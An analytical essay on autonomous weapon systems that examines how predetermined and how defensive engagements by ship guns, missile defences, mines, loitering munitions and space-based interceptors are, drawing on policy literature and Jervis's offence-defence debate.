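# Pre-programmed Defensive and Offensive Autonomous Weapon Engagements: Predictability and Risk

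## How a weapon can fire without an operator choosing the target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and engage them, meaning use force against them, without further action by an operator. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations only in 2014, and they still disagree about what the term covers.

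Much of that discussion concerns machines that would search for people or vehicles to attack. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, shells or drones by pre-set rules meet less opposition, even though no operator decides on each shot. The reasoning is that a fixed response to an incoming threat is more predictable, and so less dangerous, than an autonomous attack. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which parts of the work the machine does and which parts people have done beforehand.

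### The steps of an engagement

The former US deputy secretary of defence Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. Soldiers call it the "detect-to-engage" sequence or, more bluntly, the kill chain. Writers divide it up in different ways, but six steps cover it:

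1. Detection. A sensor, most often a radar, picks up an object.
2. Tracking. A computer links the object's successive positions, which gives its speed and heading.
3. Identification. An operator or a program assigns the object to a class, such as cruise missile, fighter or airliner. Missile defence systems often send out a query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The answer can prove only that an aircraft is friendly; silence leaves it unknown.
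4. Selection. An operator or a program settles that this object, and not another, is the one to attack, and in what order to attack if there are several.
5. Firing. The weapon shoots, and a guided munition then steers itself to the target.
6. Assessment. An operator or a sensor checks whether the shot worked, which decides whether a second one follows.

Machines can perform any of these steps, and they have long been necessary for the first two because people cannot see an aircraft a hundred kilometres away. In modern air combat, machines perform nearly all of the steps. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the target, even as an image. A computer presents a radar contact, and the pilot decides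 whether to attack based on its altitude, airspeed, reply to the friend-or-foe query and the general situation. The missile may then fly to a point in the sky, switch on its seeker and home in on whatever matching aircraft it finds there. Nobody can call it back. Scharre and Horowitz still do not count it as an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the aircraft and timed the shot so that nothing else would be in the seeker's view.

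Homing torpedoes worked in the same way in the 1940s. After a submarine captain had found a ship, the German Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a propeller. A weapon can therefore carry out much of an attack by itself even when a person chooses the target.

### Who selects, and who can stop it

The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by how their targets are selected. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose engagements a person watches and can stop. Work explains the difference between the first two by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating the weapon, but activates an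 autonomous weapon before the target is chosen.

Academic writers more often describe human control in terms of a loop. With a "human in the loop", the machine waits for a person's decision before engaging, so it does not fire if the operator is distracted, confused or slow. With a "human on the loop", it engages unless a person intervenes, so the same lapse allows it to fire. With a "human out of the loop", nobody can intervene. These terms correspond roughly to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

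Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators supervising fast defensive systems may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, only the next one. US policy does not require even this much supervision for every weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

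None of these labels measures how sophisticated a machine is, since even a simple land mine has nobody in the loop once a soldier has armed it. Autonomous weapons often differ from semi-autonomous ones in how long they can search and over how wide an area. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both home in on the signals of enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres, flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Whoever fires it must already know of a particular radar, or the missile is wasted. The Israeli Harpy, a small winged drone with a warhead, covers up to 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air. Its crew can launch it with no particular radar in mind and leave it to find one. This makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon and the HARM a semi-autonomous one,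 though the HARM's seeker may be at least as sophisticated.

The boundary is less clear when a person has selected a group. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say whether anybody selected the ones they hit.

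The same machine can also fall into different classes depending on its settings, so a weapon that can select its own targets is not necessarily used that way. DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to detect people, warn them and shoot on its own. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that, according to the company, every user had chosen that mode. Anduril, an American company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

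### The defensive family and the offensive family

In all the defensive weapons, a sensor detects an incoming object and a computer directs fire at it. They differ mainly in reach. Rapid-fire ship guns, such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper, are a last line of defence against missiles. Air and missile defence batteries, such as the American Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome and the Russian S-400, cover far more ground. The S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage 36 at once at distances of up to 250 kilometres. Other interceptors protect land bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The smallest defensive weapons, active protection systems, are mounted on tanks and other armoured vehicles and fire a blast or a small projectile at an incoming anti-tank missile just before it strikes.

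Militaries automate these weapons because operators have so little time to respond. Britain's Rapier air defence missile needs six seconds from detection to launch. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than operators could handle one by one, so even a long warning time runs out. Vehicles have even less time. An active protection system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away; one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from ten metres. No person can approve or veto a shot that quickly. Boulanin and Verbruggen catalogued 17 models of active protection system, and every one goes from detection to firing without an operator. The crew can switch the system off but can hardly supervise individual shots. Commanders of larger batteries can choose, according to the threat, whether to require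 an operator's approval for each launch or allow automatic fire.

The number of states that own such weapons depends on which systems are counted. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that at least 30 states had or were developing defensive systems with an operator-supervised autonomous mode. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 89 states had automatic air defence and ten had active protection on vehicles. The gap between 30 and 89 almost certainly owes more to a wider category, which includes "semi-automatic" systems, than to two years of purchases. Both counts are old, but even the lower one shows that automatic defence was ordinary military equipment a decade ago.

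The offensive weapons go out to a target instead of waiting for it. The best known are loitering munitions, armed drones that fly over an area until they or their operators find a target. Most are remotely piloted. The Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is the classic exception. It flies to an area programmed by its crew, detects radar signals and dives into the source. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz knew of no other operational loitering munition that selected its own targets. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen listed four, all Israeli, and noted that users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences. Some missiles also select their own targets. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and, reportedly, reject buses, cars and buildings by their radar image. Its operator has to judge before launch whether civilians or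 friendly troops might be in that area, because the missile attacks without further approval.

Recent wars have added cases, and disputes about how to classify them. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets, which the manufacturer denies. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, is inconsistent about how to classify it. The paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though the V2U comes nearest, but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The difficulty is partly that CSIS sets a high standard,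 under which a drone must plan its route, navigate without satellites, find its target and work out how to strike it. The Harpy does much less than that, but for some thirty years it has met the narrower test of selecting and engaging targets.

### The claim in outline

The first argument for trusting defensive weapons more than offensive ones is that they have less freedom in where they go and what they attack. The United States developed and successfully tested a loitering munition called LOCAAS, which could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It never fielded the weapon because, according to Work, defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A ship's gun stays with the ship, has a short range and fires only at approaching objects rather than searching an area for targets.

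Scharre and Horowitz describe further limits on how militaries had used supervised defensive systems up to 2015. The systems protected staffed bases and crewed vehicles, and they fired at objects, not people. Operators on site watched them in real time and could disable them by hand if the software failed or an intruder took control of it. The US Department of Defense's rules include similar limits and exempt most such systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

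These are sensible grounds for confidence, but they concern different properties. A response is predetermined if people set the criteria for firing before activation and the system cannot change them. It is defensive if it is directed at something judged to be attacking. The Harpy's response is predetermined, because it attacks only what matches the radar signals in its program, but it is not defensive. A missile battery could be defensive without being predetermined if its software revised its own criteria in service. Most of the restraints that Scharre and Horowitz describe follow from neither property, since an army could give up supervision, or aim a guard gun at people, and still call the weapon defensive.

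So a good safety record for ship guns would not by itself show whether they were safe because of their fixed rules, their defensive purpose or the empty water around them. The land-based version of the Phalanx engages only projectiles in the air, whereas the ship version can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting bystanders or the wrong target.

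## What it means for an engagement to be predetermined

A predetermined engagement can still come as a surprise, because people have fixed only the criteria that trigger it. When a crew switches on a ship's gun, they know the rule by which it will respond, but not whether a missile will come that day or from which direction. Britain's Ministry of Defence described one such gun, the Phalanx, as "automated" in a doctrine paper that it later withdrew, as Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament.

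### What people fix and what they leave open

Every weapon that finds and strikes its own targets needs a target profile, the sensor characteristics that make an object count as a target. *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (Moyes, 2019), written for the British non-profit Article 36, calls profiles a technical necessity and adds that operators depend on them to understand what a weapon can do. *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), a later podcast from the same organisation, describes them as patterns of sensor information that are "supposed to match" an intended target. The match can be imperfect. A navy wants to shoot down anti-ship missiles, but its engineers can only specify an object closing on the ship at a certain speed, so anything else that fits that description also counts as a target.

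The engagement envelope limits where, for how long, at what types of target and how many times the system may fire. A fixed envelope can still be large. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew to a ship's estimated position and began a radar search if it found nothing there. Work explains that the search covered the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. This area is a circle whose radius is the ship's speed multiplied by the flight time, so it grows with the square of the flight time. For a ship making 30 knots, it is about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour and about 2,800 after an hour. The formula was fixed, but chance determined which other ships would be inside the circle.

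People also set a weapon's target priorities in advance. Ship guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that a missile defence system such as Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and assesses whether it is worth intercepting. Other settings prevent a weapon from firing. Crews enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the system uses to calculate zones where it is safe to shoot. Stops in the software and the mount keep Phalanx from firing into its own ship.

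Engineers make some of these choices years before the weapon goes to sea, and the crew adds others. The U.S. Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat system manuals, refers to "doctrine" that sailors enter by hand to adjust and select the ship's automated reactions to threats. Two ships with identical equipment may therefore respond differently to the same missile, even though both responses are predetermined.

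The machine still determines which object matches the profile, when to fire, and in what order to engage several targets. The results depend on what enters its sensors' field of view.

### A ship gun, step by step

Phalanx is a convenient example because much about it is public. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that does everything from search to kill assessment by itself. The Dutch maker of Goalkeeper advertises much the same for its gun. An article on the naval history site NavWeaps sets out the sequence.

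The crew loads the magazine, switches the gun on and sets it to automatic. When a search radar turning 90 times a minute picks up an object about ten nautical miles away, the software starts a track. It then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. An object must pass all three tests to be considered further. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite the same article, describe the second test more narrowly, as whether the object will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path. The difference could matter for an aircraft passing close by, which might be able to turn towards the ship without being on course to hit it.

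None of the three tests identifies the object. Phalanx does not recognise friend-or-foe replies, so a friendly jet that flies like a missile can pass all three. The operator can adjust the speed limits by hand, but the response remains predetermined because a person makes that change.

At about five miles, the software ranks the object against any others, up to six in all, and a second radar locks on. The gun opens fire at about two miles, or at whatever range the software calculates to be best. The second radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the mount adjusts its aim until they meet. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, takes about a minute to cover the ten miles and about twelve seconds to cover the last two. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun can fire for only about 21 seconds before it empties its 1,550-round magazine. It stops firing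 when the target vanishes from the radar, or when the target's speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next target or resumes searching.

A U.S. Navy training manual describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the program carries out the whole sequence. In manual mode, the operator fires the gun, but only after the system has identified a threat and displayed a "recommend fire" signal. Both modes use the same target profile. Manual mode adds a final human decision about an object the program has already classed as a threat.

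Larger batteries also have a semi-automatic mode. According to a U.S. Army (2016) manual, Patriot crews set engagement to automatic or semi-automatic and, separately, identification to automatic or manual, so they can leave identification to the computer and keep the decision to fire. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* that semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop. He describes automatic mode, which puts the operator on the loop, as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which anyone can influence the engagement.

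Air defence systems can typically be operated manually or automatically (Drone Wars UK, *Meaning-less human control*, 2021), but the operator's role varies between systems. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Operators of Germany's MANTIS, a gun system that protects bases, assess the situation in the air and decide whether to activate it. It then runs without them, though they can shut it down quickly. On the French Crotale NG, a short-range missile system, the operator has a veto but little time to use it.

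Patriot's history also shows that fixed rules can suit some targets and settings much better than others. Its automatic logic came from Safeguard, which the US Army built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and radar tracks are easier to mistake. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" in that setting, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for an operator to take part in directly.

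### Written rules, frozen classifiers and systems that revise themselves

Phalanx's three tests are hand-written rules on speed, heading and range. Anyone who knows the settings can work out on paper whether an airliner on a given course would set off the gun, though the calculation may be tedious and nobody may think to do it for the case that later goes wrong.

A learned classifier is a program that engineers train instead of writing its criteria themselves. They run thousands of labelled images or radar returns through it, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it labels most of the examples correctly. The engineers can then freeze those numbers and install the classifier in a weapon. After that, the same image always gets the same score, and nothing that happens in the field changes the classifier. It therefore meets the definition of predetermined as fully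 as Phalanx does, even though nobody specified what it responds to, and often nobody can tell.

Moyes (2019), an outline for regulation, treats this as a possible ground for prohibition because commanders may not know what conditions actually trigger the use of force. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that machine learning in weapons was still experimental because of "fundamental problems regarding predictability". A classifier keeps its faults when it is frozen. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators cannot repair, since the conditions for oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field.

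Work sees more promise in learned recognition. An analysis of combat in Afghanistan traced about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets, and human operators had made most of those mistakes. A classifier that tells a lorry from a missile launcher better than a tired soldier does would save lives, even if nobody could explain how it did so. This is a fair point about accuracy, but a classifier can make fewer mistakes than a written rule and still make them in situations nobody would have thought to check.

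Only a system that can revise its own mission parameters lacks predetermined limits. It might keep learning while in service, extend its search area or add a type of target to its list. In a mixed design, a classifier might keep learning while a separate, fixed program blocks any shot outside a marked area, so that the area is predetermined but the target profile is not. It therefore makes more sense to ask what is fixed about each parameter than about the weapon as a whole. When people write and install an update, they still fix the response before activation, but they then have a new version to test. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted that engineers had yet to develop adequate methods for testing systems that adapt by themselves.

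The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A self-revising weapon would be an obvious candidate. The prohibition might also cover some frozen classifiers, even though their responses are fixed.

### A mine, a torpedo and an interceptor drone

An anti-tank mine has about the simplest target profile possible, which is enough weight on a pressure plate. It cannot change that profile or move from where the soldier buried it, so it is as predetermined as any weapon can be. But a loaded lorry fits the profile as well as a tank does, and unless the mine has a timer, its envelope has no time limit. It may still be live after the war is over. The fixed rule is part of the danger because the mine cannot adapt when the traffic on the road changes.

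The American CAPTOR, a naval mine fielded in 1979, was also predetermined but far less indiscriminate. It lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines, and released a torpedo when it detected the right acoustic signature. Work rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low because CAPTOR's logic ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the sea, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and keep away. Only the first reason concerns the weapon itself, since the other two depend on where the navy placed the mines and whom it told about their location.

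Homing torpedoes show that an engagement can be predetermined whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The American Fido, which aircraft first dropped in combat in May 1943, carried underwater microphones around its middle and homed in on the sound of a submarine. Because noise alone does not show whose submarine is making it, the aircrew had to determine that before the drop, which makes Fido a semi-autonomous weapon. CAPTOR's torpedo also homed in on a submarine by fixed rules, but the mine had selected the target.

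A small interceptor drone might protect a base against attack drones. A ground radar finds an intruder, an operator launches the interceptor towards it, and the interceptor relies on a camera and an image classifier for the last few hundred metres. If engineers have frozen the classifier and the interceptor may strike only within a marked area and until its battery runs down, the engagement is predetermined. Although the crew can see the area's boundaries on a map, they may be unable to tell in advance whether a hobby drone, a large bird or a light aircraft against a low sun would score high enough to count as a target. They can learn what the classifier responds to only from trials, which may not have included those objects or lighting conditions.

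How far an engagement is predetermined depends on how the designers combine the classifier with older rules. If the interceptor strikes only when the radar track meets written limits and the classifier also finds a match, the classifier can only rule out targets that those limits allow, though it may let a real attacker through. If the designers drop the limits and rely on the image alone, the area and the battery still limit the attack, but nobody can say beforehand exactly which objects in that area are at risk. If the software retrained itself on each day's footage, its target profile would no longer be predetermined.

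### How far learned recognition has spread

The older ship guns have changed less than one might expect from talk of artificial intelligence. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, still describes them as the standard point defence across the fleet, built to respond automatically and faster than humans can react. The current version of Phalanx has a thermal camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. Image recognition would be an obvious addition, but in the accounts that Watts and Bode collected, the control stations that came with this version let operators identify such targets by eye before engaging them.

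In 2018 Russia's Aerospace Forces reportedly tested an air defence control system "with elements of Artificial Intelligence" for the Pantsir and S-400 batteries, and by 2020 front-line Pantsir units reportedly had it. Unnamed military sources told Russian media that the software weighs the tactical situation, the location of targets and the danger they pose, and then selects a tactic. This describes choosing a response, not recognising targets, and it leaves unclear whether engineers wrote the criteria or derived them through training. The older Tor-M1 missile system had already been described as having "artificial intellect", so the label is weak evidence of how a system works. Watts and Bode warn that public information on these functions is vague and sometimes contradictory.

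Drones have increased the demand for automatic recognition. Operators of many counter-drone systems still examine each radar track and activate each weapon by hand, which is slow when they have only seconds. To get new equipment into service faster, a memorandum of 28 September 2026 from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders a single approval process for software, intended to cut the wait for systems that have passed testing from months to days or weeks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum also orders officials to treat delays as operational risks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November requires them to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". Neither article mentions separate treatment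 for weapons that learn to recognise targets. The official push for speed is much better documented than how the new software identifies a drone.

Much then depends on testing. The US directive on autonomous weapons used to require that tests and training "ensure" a weapon met its requirements. Since 2023 they need only "provide sufficient confidence", which CNAS (2023), in an annotated copy of the text, calls a softer requirement. For a frozen classifier it may also be more realistic, since testing on a sample of images can hardly ensure how the classifier will handle others. Faster approval adds another difficulty, because each update replaces one fixed response with another, and a crew whose software changes every few weeks has little time to learn how the current version behaves.

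## What makes an engagement defensive

Almost anyone would call it defensive when Phalanx fires at a missile a few seconds away from its ship. If the ship is escorting an invasion fleet, the shot is still defensive, even though it is part of an offensive operation. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn, an American security consultant, notes that tactical defence of this kind may support strategic offence, because it protects an invading force from the people it is invading. People arguing about autonomous weapons often shift between the tactical and strategic meanings of "defensive".

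### Five senses of the word

People who call a weapon or an attack "defensive" may mean any of five things:

1. The target is an incoming munition, such as a missile, a shell or an attack drone already on its way.
2. The trigger is the other side's act. The weapon fires because somebody has attacked, or has begun to.
3. The weapon guards a fixed place or a vehicle and stays with it.
4. The purpose is protection. Whoever ordered the shot wanted to prevent harm rather than gain ground.
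5. The state's overall posture is defensive. It wants to keep what it has and has armed itself accordingly.

Engineers can program a weapon with some of the features that make an engagement defensive. A target profile can include the speed and heading of a typical missile, and an engagement envelope can confine fire to the area around a ship. No sensor can detect a purpose or a national posture, so these depend entirely on the people who deploy the weapon and can change quickly without any change to the software.

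Many weapons meet only some of these conditions. An active protection system on a tank fires only at incoming munitions and never leaves its vehicle, but it works the same way when the tank is leading an invasion. Phalanx defends its ship against fast attack boats as well as missiles, but the boats, unlike munitions, have people in them. Kallenborn counts land mines as tactical defence because they guard a place and respond to somebody's movement, although a civilian lorry can also set one off.

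A trigger makes an engagement defensive only if the act that sets it off is itself an attack. The Harpy is triggered by the other side's act, because it dives only at radars that are transmitting. But switching on a radar is not an attack, and the crew that does it may be guarding its own capital. The Harpy's owner can argue that destroying the radar protects pilots, but Kallenborn classes radar-hunting munitions as primarily offensive because their purpose is to destroy defences.

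The most workable definition of a single defensive engagement is force used against something judged to be attacking a protected person, place or vehicle. This leaves out purpose and posture, which nearly every government describes as defensive in its own case. It also includes mistakes: if a friendly jet passes Phalanx's three tests and the gun fires, the engagement is defensive even though it is a terrible mistake.

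### Aircraft, launchers and drones abroad

A cruise missile in flight can only be meant to attack, but a bomber heading for a city may be about to attack, may turn back, or may be there to find out how soon the defenders switch on their radars. If the defenders wait until it releases a bomb, they face a smaller target with less time to hit it, so they often have to treat the approach itself as the attack. Shooting down a crewed aircraft that has not fired is plainly meant to protect a place, but the target is not a munition, and the defenders have to infer the hostile act from the aircraft's behaviour. The engagement is defensive if that inference is sound. It therefore depends far more on judgement than shooting down a falling shell does, and a wrong judgement kills the aircraft's crew.

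Suppose a lorry has fired ten of its forty rockets at a town. An interceptor can stop a rocket, but hitting the lorry would stop the remaining thirty. A strike on the lorry fits the definition of a defensive engagement because the lorry is attacking. It also fits the definition of an offensive one because somebody has to find the lorry in enemy territory. Once the crew has emptied the launcher and driven off to reload, a strike would still have a protective purpose, but the lorry would no longer be attacking. LOCAAS, an American loitering munition that never entered service, would have searched for missile launchers in this way. Its protective purpose would not have reduced the number of other vehicles it might find.

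Since 2023, American policy has required no senior review for a supervised autonomous weapon that defends a deployed drone or robotic vehicle, provided that it targets equipment and not people. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could fight so long as it did not target humans, but tanks usually have people inside.

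The robot dog would satisfy three of the five senses, since it responds to an attack, guards a vehicle (itself) and aims to protect. But the crew shooting at it could truthfully call their own fire defensive too, because they are protecting their ground from an armed intruder. Calling a shot defensive therefore doesn't establish who brought about the fight. A pilot who shoots back over enemy territory protects a life, whereas the robot has nobody aboard and protects equipment that its owner chose to put at risk. A commander who wanted a fight could send the robot in and wait for somebody to shoot at it.

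### Interceptors far forward and in orbit

Missile defenders would like to hit a long-range missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its motor is burning brightly and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. The difficulty is distance. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how far an interceptor can reach by a simple formula:

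reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

Release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. It covers detecting the launch, identifying it, deciding to respond and passing on the order. If a Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds and the release time is 45 seconds, an interceptor that flies at four kilometres a second has a reach of 580 kilometres. The formula overstates the reach because it assumes that the interceptor flies at full speed from the start.

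A ship or aircraft with such interceptors would have to patrol close to the enemy's coast or border, often closer than is safe. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk for the American Physical Society, gives this as one motive for putting interceptors in orbit, because those on land, at sea or in the air cannot reach the missiles in time from safe bases.

A forward patrol would fire at a munition after its launch to protect a target that may be a city on another continent. The missile would still be climbing over the country that launched it, so calling it "incoming" would rely on a forecast of its path. That country would also see a foreign warship or aircraft near its border, without being able to tell which weapons were aboard. Fixed sites can raise similar concerns. SIPRI notes in its 2026 yearbook that the United States placed missile defences in locations that China and Russia found especially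 threatening.

It is also hard to tell whether an engagement is defensive in orbit, where there are no borders. In *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, President Trump told the Pentagon to plan a missile shield, since renamed Golden Dome, that would include large numbers of space-based interceptors. The head of the US Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, wanted them to strike as far from the United States as possible, according to TWZ's *Putting Missile Interceptors In Space Critical To Defending U.S. Citizens* (2025). The programme's director has since made them conditional on an affordable price, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. The administration has said it wants to demonstrate them by 2028, though a sceptic quoted in Scientific American expects a test for its own sake.

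The cost of the satellites depends heavily on how long the decision to release an interceptor takes, which gives whoever pays for them a strong reason to shorten it. Against a fast-burning missile whose motor stops after 100 seconds, an interceptor flying at four kilometres a second can reach 220 kilometres if it leaves after 45 seconds and 340 kilometres if it leaves after 15. Since the area it covers grows with the square of its reach, the earlier release covers about 2.4 times as much. Stein and colleagues find that a later release roughly doubles the number of satellites required. With a 30-second release, defending against a handful of such missiles from North Korea would take more than 5,000 interceptors.

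Releasing an interceptor 15 seconds after a rocket's launch leaves, as Stein and colleagues put it, "functionally no decision time". It could also lead the system to attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets, which are small research rockets. A 2003 American Physical Society study assumed that sensors would need 45 to 65 seconds to see a missile above the clouds and work out its direction. Without a breakthrough in sensing, the interceptor would leave before anybody knew where the rocket was going, and the launch itself, rather than evidence of an attack, would trigger it. Such an engagement would be defensive in purpose but would barely meet the definition, because it would involve hardly any judgement that the rocket was attacking.

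### People at a border, and attacks that have not begun

Approach is weaker evidence of an attack for an armed border sentry, such as South Korea's Super aEgis II turret, than for a ship's gun. This is true even though the sentry looks like the most defensive of weapons, since it does not move or search and protects the territory behind it. A missile on course for a ship is attacking it, but a person walking towards a fence may be a soldier, a smuggler, a deserter, a farmer or a refugee. The sentry's sensors register much the same shape and speed for all of them.

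If the turret fires because somebody has crossed a line, it is guarding a place but not responding to an attack. The warning it gives before shooting is meant to make the engagement more defensive by giving the person a chance to stop. This works only partly, because people can fail to hear the warning or understand the language. A sentry that fired only at the source of incoming shots would be much easier to call defensive, though it would protect the border less well. An army that wants to stop infiltrators will not set the turret up that way, because infiltrators take care not to shoot first.

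A strike in anticipation of an attack has a protective purpose but almost none of the other features of a defensive engagement. Trump's order calls for the means to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch" in the same line as interception in the boost phase, as if the two differed only in timing. China and Russia disagree. In a joint statement of May 2026, reported by the Miami Herald, they objected to a plan to destroy missiles at every stage of flight and "before they are launched".

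Their objection is self-interested, but the distinction behind it is sound. Before launch there is no munition in the air and perhaps no decision to attack, only preparations. To automate a strike at that stage, engineers would have to write a target profile based on signs such as a crew fuelling a missile or raising it upright, which crews also do in exercises. A strike seconds before launch might still count as defence against an attack that has begun, if anyone could know that the launch was about to happen. The earlier the strike, the more it depends on predicting what people will decide, and the harder it is to distinguish from an ordinary attack on an enemy's missiles.

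### The debate since Jervis

At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, delegates hoped to ban offensive weapons and spent much of their time trying to distinguish them from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if the line between the two was blurred.

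Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the question its modern form in 1978. He began from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, even if none of them wants war. The dilemma could ease if holding ground were easier than taking it, or if the weapons used to hold ground were visibly different from those used to take it. If the weapons did differ, peaceful states could recognise each other by what they bought, would have warning when a neighbour began to arm for conquest, and could agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack.

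Jervis proposed that a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Fortresses and nuclear mines that block an invasion route pass this test. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield, although anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they must wait for the other side to come to them. Most weapons that militaries now describe as automatic defences are ambiguous by this test. Patriot batteries travel with an army, Phalanx goes wherever its ship goes, and active protection helps tanks advance under fire. Even forts can serve aggression. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that fortifications in the west would leave the countries of central Europe without French help.

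Nuclear deterrence reverses the test. If two states deter each other because each can destroy the other's cities, a state that can protect its own cities can attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore argued that defending cities is offensive in this setting, while defending missile silos only preserves the ability to retaliate. A Golden Dome interceptor might destroy a warhead on its way to Chicago, which is clearly a defensive engagement, and still belong to a system that Moscow reasonably regards as a step towards a first strike. China and Russia make a similar argument in their statement, where they insist that strategic offensive and defensive weapons are interconnected.

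According to Air University (2025), Beijing has also complained that the interceptors would weaponize space. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* calls Russia's version of this complaint highly hypocritical, because Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the complaint about the shield is wrong.

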